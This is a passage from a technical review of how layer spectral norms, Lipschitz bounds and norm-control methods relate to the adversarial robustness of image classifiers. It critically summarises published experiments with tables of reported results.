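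ReLU complicates this. At a given input, it passes some coordinates and blocks the rest, which amounts to multiplying by a diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros. Scaman and Virmaux therefore write the Lipschitz constant as the largest value, over all inputs x, of

‖M_K D_{K−1}(x) M_{K−1} … D_1(x) M_1‖₂

ReLU can bring two layers into better alignment by blocking coordinates. Suppose the first layer's strongest output direction is (1, 1)/√2 and the second layer stretches (1, −1)/√2 most. These directions are perpendicular, so without ReLU the first layer's strongest output has no component along the direction the second layer stretches most. If ReLU blocks the second coordinate, (1, 0)/√2 remains, and its component along (1, −1)/√2 is half the original length.

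Scaman and Virmaux calculate how much ReLU can align two random directions in a space with many dimensions. Even with the most favourable choice of coordinates to block, only 1/π of the length remains. If each layer also has one singular value far above the rest, the bound is too high by a factor of about π for every ReLU between layers. Eight layers have seven ReLUs between them, and π⁷ is about 3,020, so the bound of 6,561 would fall to about 2.2.

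Trained layers are not random, and they usually have several large singular values, so a change that misses the direction a layer stretches most may still lie along one it stretches nearly as much. Scaman and Virmaux therefore regard a factor of π per layer as the best improvement this kind of analysis could give. To compute their tighter bound, SeqLip, they take neighbouring layers in pairs and search for the worst pattern of blocked coordinates between the two layers of each pair. They compared SeqLip with the product bound and with the largest amplification they could find by searching over inputs, using two sets of networks. Networks in the first set had only two inputs, few enough to search on a fine grid, and those in the second classified handwritten digits from MNIST.

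| Network | Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Largest amplification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two inputs | 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| Fully connected, two inputs | 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 |
| Fully connected, two inputs | 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| Fully connected, two inputs | 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 5 | 790 | 335 | 22.2 |
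| Convolutional, MNIST | 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 10 | 4,500,000 | 820,000 | 107.8 |

The grid search comes close to the true constant, so for the two-input networks the product bound is about 5 times too high with four layers and over 1,100 times too high with ten. For the digit networks, the search probably missed the worst inputs, so the true constants may be well above the values in the last column. Still, going from four layers to ten multiplied the bound by about 26,000 but the largest amplification found by only 4.

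No practical method closes this gap for large networks. Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Their SeqLip method lowered the bound on AlexNet from 36.2 million to 5.45 million, but they do not establish how far the new bound is from the exact constant.

### The margin and the safe radius

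To judge robustness from a limit on how far the scores can move, we also need to know how far they must move to change the prediction. That distance depends on the margin q, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up.

Suppose the network predicts class j, and the attacker wants class i to win. The attacker must close a gap of at least q between the two scores. The most efficient way is to lower score j and raise score i by equal amounts. Moving each by q/2 changes the scores by a Euclidean distance of √(q²/4 + q²/4) = q/√2, so any shorter move leaves the prediction as it was. Since a change Δx in the image moves the scores by at most L‖Δx‖₂, the prediction cannot change as long as

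‖Δx‖₂ < q / (√2 L)

The right-hand side is the safe radius, which Tsuzuku and colleagues derive in this form. An upper bound on L can replace L, but the radius is then smaller.

With a margin of 5 and the product bound of 6,561, the radius is about 0.0005. The smallest change that an ordinary image file can store, one brightness step in one pixel value, has a length of 1/255, or about 0.004, so the guarantee doesn't cover any change that could appear in such a file. With the same eight layer norms but a true constant of 2.2, as in the idealized calculation with π, the radius would be 1.6, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10.

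A small constant does not imply a large radius either. A network with L = 10 and a margin of 1 has a safe radius of 0.07, while one with L = 100 and a margin of 20 has a radius of 0.14. The second network is ten times as sensitive by its Lipschitz constant, but its safe radius is twice as large. Similarly, multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 makes the scores, the margin and L ten times as large but leaves the predictions and the safe radius unchanged. Ordinary training encourages such growth because the usual loss function keeps falling as the margin increases. Liang and Huang also prove that a robust network can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant.

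Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much each step shrinks the guaranteed radius for a convolutional network trained on MNIST in the usual way. Their upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L was 39.9 times the largest gradient they found anywhere. Replacing the global constant with the local constant around each image would have enlarged the radius by a further factor of only 1.13. The smallest adversarial change that an attack found was 1.82 times the radius from the local constant. Together, these factors make the guaranteed radius about 80 times smaller than the attack's result, and nearly all of the loss comes from the upper bound on L.

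They also trained networks to have a large guaranteed radius. During training they added √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class, where c is the desired radius, so the correct class had to outscore every other class by more than that amount. Merely scaling up the scores doesn't help the network meet this requirement, and the training produced useful guarantees. But a very large c makes the requirement too strict, and the best solution is then a function that gives every image the same scores, which is perfectly stable but useless as a classifier.

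### The two-layer bound

The formula of Raghunathan and colleagues for a network with one hidden layer rests on the same reasoning, but uses the last layer's weights more precisely. The first layer and its nonlinear function turn an image change of length ε√d into a hidden change of length at most ε√d · σ(W). The score difference between classes i and j depends on the hidden values only through the weights V_i − V_j, so an attack can shift it by at most

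ε√d · σ(W) · ‖V_i − V_j‖₂

If the correct class j leads every other class i by more than this bound, no attack within the budget can succeed. The factor ‖V_i − V_j‖₂ is at most √2 · σ(V), so the bound is at least as tight as the one from the general safe radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues use a version for deeper networks that replaces σ(W) with the product bound for all earlier layers.

The factor √d can make the required lead large. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so at ε = 0.1 the correct class must lead by 2.8 · σ(W) · ‖V_i − V_j‖₂. An attacker could get the full effect of this factor only if the direction the first layer stretches most involved every pixel equally. Otherwise, when every pixel changes by the full ε, part of the change falls outside that direction.

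Raghunathan and colleagues compared the spectral bound with their own certificate, which searches over a relaxed version of the ReLU patterns and pixel changes together. They trained five networks with 500 hidden units in different ways, and the certificate was tighter than the spectral bound for all of them. They tested the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly adjusts the image to increase the network's error while staying within the budget. At ε = 0.1, PGD made the adversarially trained network misclassify only about 11% of test images, but even the tighter certificate could not guarantee an error rate close to that. For the network trained to do well on the certificate, PGD caused about 15% errors, and the certificate guaranteed that no attack could cause more than 35%. A large bound is therefore weak evidence that a network is fragile, especially if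 its training ignored the bound.

### Rescaling a ReLU network

Another problem with using a single layer's norm is that rescaling the weights can change it by any positive factor without changing the network's behaviour. ReLU satisfies φ(10z) = 10φ(z), so multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 10 makes its outputs ten times larger. Dividing the second layer's weights by 10, while leaving its biases unchanged, cancels this exactly. The scores for every image and the adversarial samples stay the same, but if both norms were 3 before, they are now 30 and 0.3.

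The product of the norms is still 9, but scaling each hidden unit separately can change it. In the network with layers diag(3, 0.5) and then diag(0.5, 3), multiplying the second hidden unit's incoming weights by 6 and dividing its outgoing weights by 6 turns the layers into diag(3, 3) and diag(0.5, 0.5). The network computes the same function, but the product bound falls from 9 to 1.5, which in this case is the true Lipschitz constant.

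| Quantity | Scale a whole layer and undo it in the next | Scale single units and undo it in the next layer | Scale the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the scaled layer | Changes | Can change | Changes |
| Product bound | Same | Can change | Changes |
| True Lipschitz constant | Same | Same | Changes |
| Margin divided by the product bound | Same | Can change | Same |
| Margin divided by the true constant | Same | Same | Same |

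Only the measure in the last row stays the same under all three rewritings, but researchers cannot compute it for large networks. The margin divided by the product bound is the next best choice for comparing two models. It is a valid lower limit on robustness under every rewriting, so one may use the one that gives the largest value.

Comparing one layer's norm across two models requires some reason to think that both have the same scale. Weight decay gives a partial reason, because it penalizes the sum of all squared weights, and for two neighbouring layers with a fixed product that sum is smallest when both layers have the same sum of squared weights. Two ReLU networks with the same design and training recipe are therefore more comparable than two models from different laboratories, although training may stop well before the layers are balanced. The safest comparison is between two versions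 of one network that differ only in the layer in question. If that layer's norm falls from 3 to 2, the product bound falls by a third. The true Lipschitz constant may fall by more or less, or rise if the change aligns the layer better with its neighbours.

### Batch normalization

Batch normalization makes the scale of a convolution's weights even more arbitrary. For each channel, it takes the value z from the convolution and returns

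γ · (z − μ) / √(v + c) + β

where μ and v are the channel's mean and variance, γ and β are numbers learned in training, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With the stored statistics of a finished classifier, this amounts to multiplying each channel by γ/√(v + c) and adding a shift that has no effect on sensitivity.

Multiplying the convolution's weights by 10 also multiplies the standard deviation √v by 10. Batch normalization divides by √v, which cancels the factor, so the next layer needs no adjustment. Soleymani and colleagues note this invariance for normalization in general. The raw norm of a convolution that feeds into batch normalization can therefore take almost any value without affecting the network.

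The remedy is to treat the convolution and its normalization as one layer, as Tsuzuku and colleagues do. This means multiplying each output channel's kernel weights by that channel's γ/√(v + c) and computing the norm of the result. Multiplying the separate norms of the convolution and the normalization also gives a valid upper bound, but often a poor one. Suppose the convolution acts as diag(3, 0.5), the stored standard deviations are 3 and 0.5, and γ is 1 for both channels. The normalization is diag(1/3, 2). The product of the separate norms is 3 × 2 = 6, but the merged layer is the identity matrix, which has a norm of 1.

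When power iteration uses automatic differentiation, the network must be in evaluation mode so that normalization uses the stored statistics. Normalization can be merged into a convolution only when no nonlinear function separates the two. Some networks place normalization after an addition and before ReLU, where there is no single convolution to merge it into. In that case, normalization counts as a separate layer, and its norm is the largest absolute value of γ/√(v + c) over the channels.

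Experiments by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny show that a convolution's raw norm can be misleading. In a small digit-recognition network, he clipped the convolution's norm to lower and lower values during training. The norm of the batch normalization layer after it rose, so the norm of the two layers merged fell only slightly. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with every convolution clipped to a norm of 1, some merged norms were still far above 1. He then tried several ways of handling the normalization layers and tested each network with PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimization to search for small adversarial changes.

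| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 94.8% | 22.2% | 13.9% |
| Convolutions clipped to 1 | 95.3% | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| Convolutions and normalization clipped separately | 90.6% | 26.0% | 41.5% |
| Convolutions and merged layers clipped | 94.6% | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| Convolutions clipped, normalization removed | 92.1% | 41.4% | 56.3% |

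Clipping the merged layers kept clean accuracy high, whereas clipping the normalization separately lowered it by more than four percentage points. Under PGD, however, the accuracies of all the networks with normalization were within four points of one another, and only removing normalization made a large difference. This may be partly because the merged layers' norms were still approaching their target of 1. The table also has no unclipped network without normalization, so readers cannot tell how much of the gain in the last row came from clipping. Removing normalization does not work for every network. Deep Layer Aggregation, a more complex network, did no better than chance without it.

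Merging cannot capture the exponential growth that Soleymani and colleagues proved possible, because that growth comes from recomputing the statistics for each batch. Their proof starts from two nearly identical batches, one with no variation in some direction and the other with a little. Normalization magnifies that small variation at each layer until the outputs are far apart. They also prove that, with a simple linear classifier added, an input with a comfortable margin changes class after a perturbation whose size shrinks exponentially with the network's depth.

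Their own measurements suggest that such pairs are rare. The gap within each constructed pair grew exponentially with depth, as predicted, but for randomly chosen neighbouring inputs the median and 95th-percentile gaps stayed almost flat. An attacker, however, does not choose inputs at random. With stored statistics, though, the product of the merged norms remains a valid bound.

### Which layer to measure

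In a simple chain, every layer counts equally in the product bound, because halving any one norm halves the product. Two papers nevertheless treat certain layers as special.

Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019), in *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks based on Lyapunov Theory*, borrow a method that engineers use to prove that a chain of physical systems is stable. They give each layer two numbers, δ and ν, and require that any input change Δu and the resulting output change Δy satisfy

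Δu · Δy ≥ δ‖Δy‖₂² + ν‖Δu‖₂²

A larger δ forces the output to change less. They state that a layer meets this requirement if its spectral norm is at most 1/δ² + 2|ν|/δ, and that the whole network meets a similar one if the layers' values of ν and δ are compatible. The network's ν must then be smaller than the first layer's ν, and its δ smaller than the last layer's δ. From this they conclude that the first and last layers may have the largest effect on robustness, though their introduction states this without the "may".

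The result gives sufficient conditions for stability, and the first and last layers' numbers are prominent in those conditions because of how the proof joins the layers. It does not follow that a real network depends more on those layers' weights. One can raise the first layer's norm tenfold and lower the second's tenfold without changing the network's robustness, so a rule that ranks layers by the effect of their norms needs some way to fix the scale.

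The step from a layer's norm to the inequality also seems wrong. A layer whose weights are all zero has a norm of 0 and so meets any limit. Its output never changes, so the left side of the inequality is 0, while the right side is ν‖Δu‖₂². The inequality therefore fails whenever ν is positive, and the method requires a positive ν for the first layer. The inequality does imply a limit on the norm, because a layer that satisfies it cannot amplify a change by more than √(1/δ² + 2|ν|/δ).

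The paper's measurements point to the same problem. For a three-layer digit network with δ = 0.89 and ν = 0.28, the stated formula limits the output change to √1.89 · ε, which is 0.138 for an attack of length 0.1. The measured average was 0.244. Rahnama and colleagues list the limit as 0.435, which results from putting ε inside the square root without squaring it. Under the stated formula, all nine averages they report for regularized networks exceed the limit. Regularization did make the network less sensitive, since the same attack moved an ordinary network's output by 1.233. But the experiment limited the norms throughout the network, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the first and last layers.

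Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, examined trained weights instead. They adversarially trained ResNet-18 and a wider residual network on CIFAR-10, at budgets of up to 12/255. They then took the largest absolute weight in each 3 × 3 kernel and averaged these values over each layer. The first two layers had much higher averages than the rest. They inferred that these two layers are mainly responsible for passing perturbations on, and conjectured that they matter more for robustness than the other layers.

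Their measure uses a kernel's largest absolute weight. It is not the spectral norm, and it does not limit the effect of an ℓ∞ change, although they present it as doing so. The ℓ∞ norm of a layer depends on the sum of a kernel's absolute weights. This sum is 0.9 for a kernel with nine weights of 0.1, and 0.3 for a kernel with a single weight of 0.3. The measure ranks the second kernel as more sensitive, but the same ℓ∞ change to the input can change the first kernel's output three times as much.

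The number of input channels also affects the measure. Each output of ResNet-18's first convolution is a sum of 27 weighted values (3 channels times 9 positions), while each output of its last convolution is a sum of 4,608. Common initialization schemes set the typical size of a weight in inverse proportion to the square root of this number, so the first layer starts with weights about 13 times as large as the last layer's. This could explain some of the first layer's lead, but not why the second convolution stands out from the next three, which have the same number of channels. Batch normalization is another reason to doubt the measure, because it makes the scale of the raw weights arbitrary in every layer it comes directly after.

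Sridhar and colleagues also point to an experiment in which they rounded the values inside the network to a coarse grid, but it gives the conjecture only thin support. Rounding after the first convolution of a ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 raised its accuracy from 48.8% to 51.0% on adversarial samples made against the unrounded network. The gain vanished when the attack took the rounding into account, with accuracy falling to 48.7%. A network trained at only 2/255 kept a small part of its gain under that attack, with 20.8% accuracy compared with 19.4% without rounding.

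An attacker directly controls the input of the first layer only, and can change it along the direction that layer stretches most, limited only by the valid range of pixel values. To exploit a later layer in the same way, the attacker needs the earlier layers to pass on a change in the right direction. If a paper gives only one norm, the first layer's, merged with any normalization, is therefore the easiest to interpret, although later layers may not respond to the change it amplifies. There is little reason to give only one, however, because each merged norm takes a few seconds to compute, and all 20 convolutions in ResNet-18, counting those on its shortcuts, take less than two minutes.

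## Do smaller layer norms go with greater robustness?

In theory, a network is guaranteed to be robust if its layer norms are small enough compared with the margin, but large norms don't establish whether it is robust. Trained networks usually have norms far too large for the guarantee, so only experiments can show whether smaller norms help in practice.

One claim is that lowering the layer norms during training makes a network harder to attack. Another is that, among networks already trained, those with smaller norms tend to be more robust. Either could be true without the other. A penalty on the norms might improve robustness by reducing overfitting, even if norms are useless for comparing models from different sources. Smaller norms might also correlate with greater robustness across a set of models only because some training recipe changes both.

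### What a fair test needs

Testing either claim requires a strong attack, because weak attacks overstate robust accuracy and may do so more for one network than for another. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), for instance, computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss curves sharply near the image, this single step can miss an adversarial sample that PGD would find by taking many small steps. AutoAttack is a stronger attack than PGD.

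The experimenters must also state the attack budget and choose one at which the networks' accuracies can differ. If every network's accuracy drops to zero, the comparison can't show which is more robust.

The networks being compared should have similar clean accuracy. An image that a network misclassifies without an attack also counts as an error under attack, so a penalty that only improves clean accuracy can look like a defence. A network can also gain robustness by giving up accuracy, as a constant function does in the extreme case.

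The last requirement is to measure the right norm, σ(M), with any batch normalization merged into the layer. Many penalties act on the reshaped kernel instead, which can leave σ(M) much larger than intended. Results from a single training run may also partly reflect chance, since the same recipe produces a slightly different network each time.

### Norm penalties in ordinary training

Yoshida and Miyato's penalty adds the squared norms of all layers, times a constant, to the training loss. In *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, they tested it on four pairs of networks and image collections, training each with batches of 64 and of 4,096 images. It gave the best test accuracy in six of the eight settings. For a 40-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, the penalty raised accuracy with large batches from 63.9%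 to 69.7%, while weight decay raised it to 67.1%. The length of the loss gradient with respect to the test images grew along with the gap between training and test accuracy.

Yoshida and Miyato found good evidence that this penalty improves ordinary accuracy, but they never attacked the networks they trained with it, and they penalized the reshaped kernels. Pan and Mishra describe the penalty as one of the most promising defences against adversarial samples, but evidence that it improves robustness has to come from other work.

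In *Fast Approximate Spectral Normalization for Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Pan and Mishra attacked networks trained with this penalty and with their own faster version. They used VGG16 to classify German traffic signs and LeNet-5, a much smaller network, to classify road photographs by the steering required (left, right or centre). The attacks were FGSM, Carlini–Wagner, JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels, and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point where the prediction changes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

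| Data and penalty | No attack | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | JSMA | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, none | 83.45 | 61.04 | 45.62 | 77.58 | 40.06 |
| Traffic signs, Yoshida and Miyato | 91.72 | 88.25 | 76.31 | 88.23 | 69.30 |
| Traffic signs, Pan and Mishra | 95.46 | 92.92 | 87.05 | 91.57 | 88.94 |
| Road photographs, none | 99.71 | 8.3 | 5.62 | 17.58 | 4.06 |
| Road photographs, Yoshida and Miyato | 98.57 | 69.9 | 34.34 | 78.23 | 29.30 |
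| Road photographs, Pan and Mishra | 99.43 | 71.4 | 40.05 | 82.34 | 34.94 |

These are the largest gains that anyone in this literature attributes to a norm penalty alone. On the traffic signs, the penalties also raised clean accuracy by 8 to 12 points, which accounts for some of the gain there. On the road photographs, clean accuracy was nearly equal with and without the penalties, so it cannot explain why accuracy under FGSM rose from 8.3% to about 70%.

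The attacks are the weak point of this evidence. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then tell the 43 kinds of traffic sign apart. Yet Pan and Mishra report that accuracy with their penalty fell below 50% only when FGSM's budget reached 0.64, so FGSM was missing adversarial samples that certainly existed. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner search for the smallest change that gets an image misclassified. With enough steps they should succeed on almost every image, and the informative result is the size of the change. An accuracy of 88.94% under DeepFool suggests that the attack often stopped before finding such a change.

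The figures also need checking. Seven of the nine results for DeepFool, JSMA and Carlini–Wagner on the traffic signs have the same two digits after the decimal point as the corresponding results on the road photographs, such as 45.62 and 5.62, or 88.94 and 34.94. This is hard to explain by chance and may be a copying error. The abstract gives the average improvement in robustness over the earlier penalty as 61%, while the tables show gains of 1.5 to 19.6 percentage points.

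Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, got a very different result for Yoshida and Miyato's spectral penalty. They trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST in four ways. The first was ordinary training with weight decay, and the second added the spectral penalty. The third penalized the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input, at the training images. The fourth used their own penalty, which was the volume of a box computed for each image to contain all the scores an attacker could reach.

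| Training | Spectral measure | Clean error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.19 | 0.92% | 96.55% |
| Spectral penalty | 4.17 | 0.95% | 97.53% |
| Jacobian penalty | 5.07 | 2.74% | 71.73% |
| Box penalty | 6.83 | 2.26% | 12.62% |

The spectral penalty cut the spectral measure by 42% with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but the adversarial error hardly changed. The box of reachable scores even grew in volume, from 4.6 × 10¹² to 7.1 × 10¹³, which is equivalent to widening it by about a third in each of the ten scores.

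The adversarial error in this table is the share of test images for which Wang and colleagues could not rule out an adversarial sample when each pixel may change by up to 5% of its range. They calculated this bound without running an attack. The calculation replaces each ReLU with looser linear limits, so it overestimates the error, often greatly for networks that were not trained to lower it. Their own penalty uses the same calculation, which gives it an advantage. The true error of the other networks may be far below 97%, and the spectral penalty might have lowered it without visibly changing the bound. Each row also comes from a single training run. The comparison does show that a large cut in the spectral measure need not bring a network any closer to a useful guarantee.

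### Clipping singular values under AutoAttack

Liang and Huang ran the most thorough test of norm control without adversarial training. They trained VGG-11, ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNetX-200MF on CIFAR-10. In some runs, they used Sedghi and colleagues' method to clip each convolution's singular values to a chosen maximum. In others, they used weight decay or "norm decay", their own penalty on each layer's ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm.

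All the networks had almost zero robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 4/255, so norm control alone did not protect them at the budgets researchers normally use. Liang and Huang reduced the budget to 1/255, a single brightness step in each pixel value, to see any differences between the networks. The table gives clean and robust accuracy, in percent, for the networks with clipped singular values.

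| Maximum singular value | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | SENet-18 | RegNetX-200MF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 90.4 / 60.2 | 93.2 / 37.0 | 93.1 / 35.7 | 91.8 / 34.8 |
| 2.0 | 89.9 / 56.7 | 93.8 / 39.8 | 94.2 / 37.4 | 92.4 / 28.8 |
| 1.5 | 90.0 / 54.1 | 94.2 / 43.2 | 93.8 / 35.2 | 93.0 / 29.0 |
| 1.0 | 89.1 / 52.2 | 94.0 / 41.7 | 94.2 / 35.6 | 93.4 / 28.8 |
| 0.5 | 87.6 / 48.8 | 93.6 / 35.2 | 93.8 / 30.5 | 93.9 / 27.7 |
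| 0.1 | 85.9 / 55.1 | 91.9 / 44.1 | 90.4 / 31.6 | 91.8 / 28.5 |

Whether clipping raised or lowered robustness depended on the network. VGG-11 became less robust at every level of clipping, losing 11.4 points at a maximum of 0.5. ResNet-18 became more robust at four of the five levels, gaining 6.2 points at a maximum of 1.5 and 7.1 at 0.1. SENet-18 barely changed under mild clipping and lost four or five points under strong clipping. RegNetX-200MF lost about six points almost regardless of the level.

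Differences in clean accuracy do not explain this pattern. RegNetX-200MF had the same clean accuracy with a maximum of 0.1 as without clipping, but its robust accuracy was 6.3 points lower. ResNet-18 had higher clean and robust accuracy with a maximum of 1.5 than without clipping.

Chance probably doesn't explain it either. The other penalties should hardly affect a network at their lowest weight, 0.00001, so their results there show roughly how much robust accuracy varies between runs. These results differ from those without a penalty by up to about four points in either direction. The small changes in SENet-18 are within that range, but the loss in VGG-11 and the gains in ResNet-18 at 1.5 and 0.1 are well outside it.

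Liang and Huang conclude that controlling the norms does not improve robustness and may slightly reduce it. That is a fair summary across the four networks, but it leaves out the consistent gains in ResNet-18. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny also found a gain in ResNet-18, of 2.3 points under PGD, when he clipped the spectral norms of its convolutions to 1.

At a higher strength of 0.01, the other penalties (weight decay and both versions of norm decay) lowered the robust accuracy of all four networks. Weight decay lowered it by 3.9 to 12.2 points, while raising their clean accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 points. Liang and Huang suggest that limiting the weights restricts the solutions available to the network, so that staying accurate requires giving up some stability around the images, but they do not test this explanation.

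Batch normalization makes these results harder to interpret, because weight decay may shrink the raw norms without making the merged layers any less sensitive. Liang and Huang noticed that the norms of some normalization layers grew enormously as the convolutions shrank. They repeated the norm-decay experiments with each normalization layer's norm held to at most 5, and robust accuracy stayed about the same. But even with this limit, a merged layer's norm can be several times that of its convolution. These experiments show that controlling the raw norms is unreliable, but the effect of controlling the merged norms is less certain.

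### Orthogonal layers

One can also constrain each layer's norm instead of penalizing large norms. In Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues proposed in 2017, training pushes each layer's weights towards an orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all 1. Liang and Huang read the published results as showing slightly better robustness in most cases and worse robustness in some. They left the method out of their experiments because it works on the reshaped kernel and may not control the layer's true norm.

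In 2019, Li and colleagues made the whole layer matrix orthogonal, which limits its norm to 1. They combined this constraint with GroupSort, a nonlinear function that sorts small groups of values instead of setting the negative ones to zero. Liang and Huang ran AutoAttack on the best released network and measured 72.2% clean accuracy and 8.4% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best adversarially trained networks of the time reached 59.5%.

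For a network without adversarial training, 8.4% is still better than the near-zero results for clipping. But Liang and Huang point out that the improvement might come from the new nonlinear function. An ℓ∞ budget also puts this design at a disadvantage, because orthogonal layers limit sensitivity to changes measured by Euclidean distance.

### Norm control with adversarial training

The most consistent evidence in favour of smaller norms comes from networks that also had adversarial training. Farnia and colleagues set a maximum norm β. After each training step, if a layer's spectral norm σ(M) was above β, they divided the layer's weights by σ(M)/β. They tried four to six values of β for each network and kept the one that did best on 500 held-out images. None of the networks used batch normalization, weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off units during training), so the norms of the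 weights were the layers' actual norms.

They tested 42 combinations of network, image dataset and training method, 32 of which included adversarial training. They attacked each of these 32 with the method they had used to train it. Norm control raised test accuracy under attack in 27 and left it unchanged in the other five. The gains were largest on CIFAR-10. MNIST left little room for improvement because accuracy was often already above 95%. The table gives accuracy under a 15-step PGD attack for some of the CIFAR-10 networks.

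| Network | Training images, without → with norm control | Test images, without → with norm control |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99% → 92% | 50% → 62% |
| Inception | 99% → 100% | 53% → 58% |
| ResNet | 99% → 100% | 49% → 55% |
| Fully connected, two hidden layers | 93% → 66% | 35% → 48% |

Without norm control, AlexNet resisted the attack on 99% of its training images but only half of the test images. It had overfitted to the adversarial samples it was trained on. Norm control narrowed the gap from 49 points to 30. Farnia and colleagues had predicted this kind of effect. They prove upper limits on how much worse a network can do on test images than on training images under attack, and those limits grow with the product of the layer norms. For training without attacks, the relevant quantity is

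σ(W_1)² · … · σ(W_K)² · Σ ‖W_k‖_F² / σ(W_k)²

where ‖W_k‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared weights in layer k. Under attack, the product appears again with a factor that grows with the budget. The theorems for attacks require a smooth nonlinear function, which excludes ReLU, but the experiments gave similar results for ReLU and a smooth alternative.

If the benefit comes from less overfitting, other methods that reduce overfitting should help too, and they did. For AlexNet under PGD, accuracy on the validation images was 48% with no such method, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalization, 55% with weight decay and 60% with norm control. Weight decay alone gave more than half the gain from norm control. The comparison gives norm control an advantage, since Farnia and colleagues tuned β but reported only one setting for each of the other methods.

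Another comparison better isolates the effect of the true norm. Limiting the norms of the reshaped kernels instead let the true norms rise above 7, and validation accuracy was 55%, compared with 60% when the true norms were 1.60. The network, the attack and the nominal limit were the same. This is one of the few direct indications that lowering σ(M) itself makes a difference, although it comes from one network and apparently one run of each method.

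This study does well on the norm by the standards of a fair test, and moderately on the attack, since 15 steps of PGD are far stronger than FGSM but weaker than AutoAttack. The paper does not give clean accuracy for the adversarially trained networks. Its Euclidean budget on CIFAR-10 was 2.44, or 5% of the average length of an image, which would make the average length about 49. That is too high for pixel values from 0 to 1, since even a completely white image would have a length of only 55. The values must have been on another scale, so the budget is not comparable with the usual 0.5.

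Farnia and colleagues also controlled the norms of AlexNet without adversarial training. The network became more robust to all three attacks they tried, but less so than with adversarial training alone.

### Raising the norm on purpose

If small layer norms help robustness, large ones should hurt it. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. Engineers often want networks they can compress, for example by keeping only the largest singular values of each layer. This works best when a few singular values are much larger than the others, which also makes the spectral norm larger for a fixed Frobenius norm.

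The sum of the squared singular values equals the squared Frobenius norm. A matrix with 100 singular values of 1 has a Frobenius norm of 10 and a spectral norm of 1. A matrix with one singular value of 8 and 99 of about 0.6 has the same Frobenius norm but a spectral norm of 8. The second matrix is much easier to compress, and an attacker who finds the input direction it amplifies most can change the layer's output eight times as much with an input change of the same size.

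In their first experiment, Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST. They penalized the sum of the first layer's singular values, which pushes most of them towards zero, and rescaled the weights at every step to keep the Frobenius norm constant. As the penalty grew stronger, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacker's changes to the input also aligned more closely with the layer's largest singular directions, and they changed the vector of hidden values by a larger fraction of its length. The attack was thus exploiting the directions that the spectral norm measures. None of the other experiments checked whether this happened.

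They found the same decline in larger networks, including a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and it persisted under adversarial training. Their main attack was AutoPGD, an improved version of PGD that is part of AutoAttack. They attacked adversarially trained networks with the standard perturbation budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and the others with a quarter of these. To account for differences in clean accuracy, they also reported robust accuracy as a fraction of it.

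Concentrating the singular values raises the largest one, but it also removes directions that the network might need to tell the classes apart, and this could be what reduces robustness. A second set of experiments partly answers this objection. Barsbey and colleagues raised the fixed Frobenius norm of all layers in a fully connected network, without any penalty that concentrates the weights, and robust accuracy fell again. Unlike concentration, however, the larger overall scale did not make the network vulnerable to universal adversarial changes, which are single patterns that fool it on many images.

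Their results also suggest why penalties on weights can have mixed effects on robustness. Group lasso, a common penalty for making networks compressible, shrinks the weights overall, which favours robustness, but also concentrates them in fewer rows, which works against it. In their experiments, the second effect eventually outweighed the first.

### Single-frequency noise

A narrower test uses an attack based on the theory of convolutional layers. With circular padding and a single channel, the singular directions of a layer are waves, so a wave of the right frequency changes the layer's output more than any other change of the same size. In 2019 Tsuzuku and Sato used this to build the single Fourier attack, which adds one wave pattern to every image. The attacker chooses only the frequency and strength of the wave and doesn't need access to the network's weights.

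In *Absum*, Kanai, Ida and colleagues (2019) reasoned that limiting the true spectral norm should weaken this attack. They tested this on five image datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using Sedghi and colleagues' exact method. Networks with the limit resisted the attack better than those with weight decay or an ℓ1 penalty on the weights. They were also more robust to high-frequency noise and to PGD samples made against a different network.

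This supports the causal claim for one kind of change, but an attacker who can use the network's gradients can make many changes other than adding a single wave. Against such attacks, Kanai and colleagues report an improvement only for their own penalty, and only when it is combined with adversarial training.

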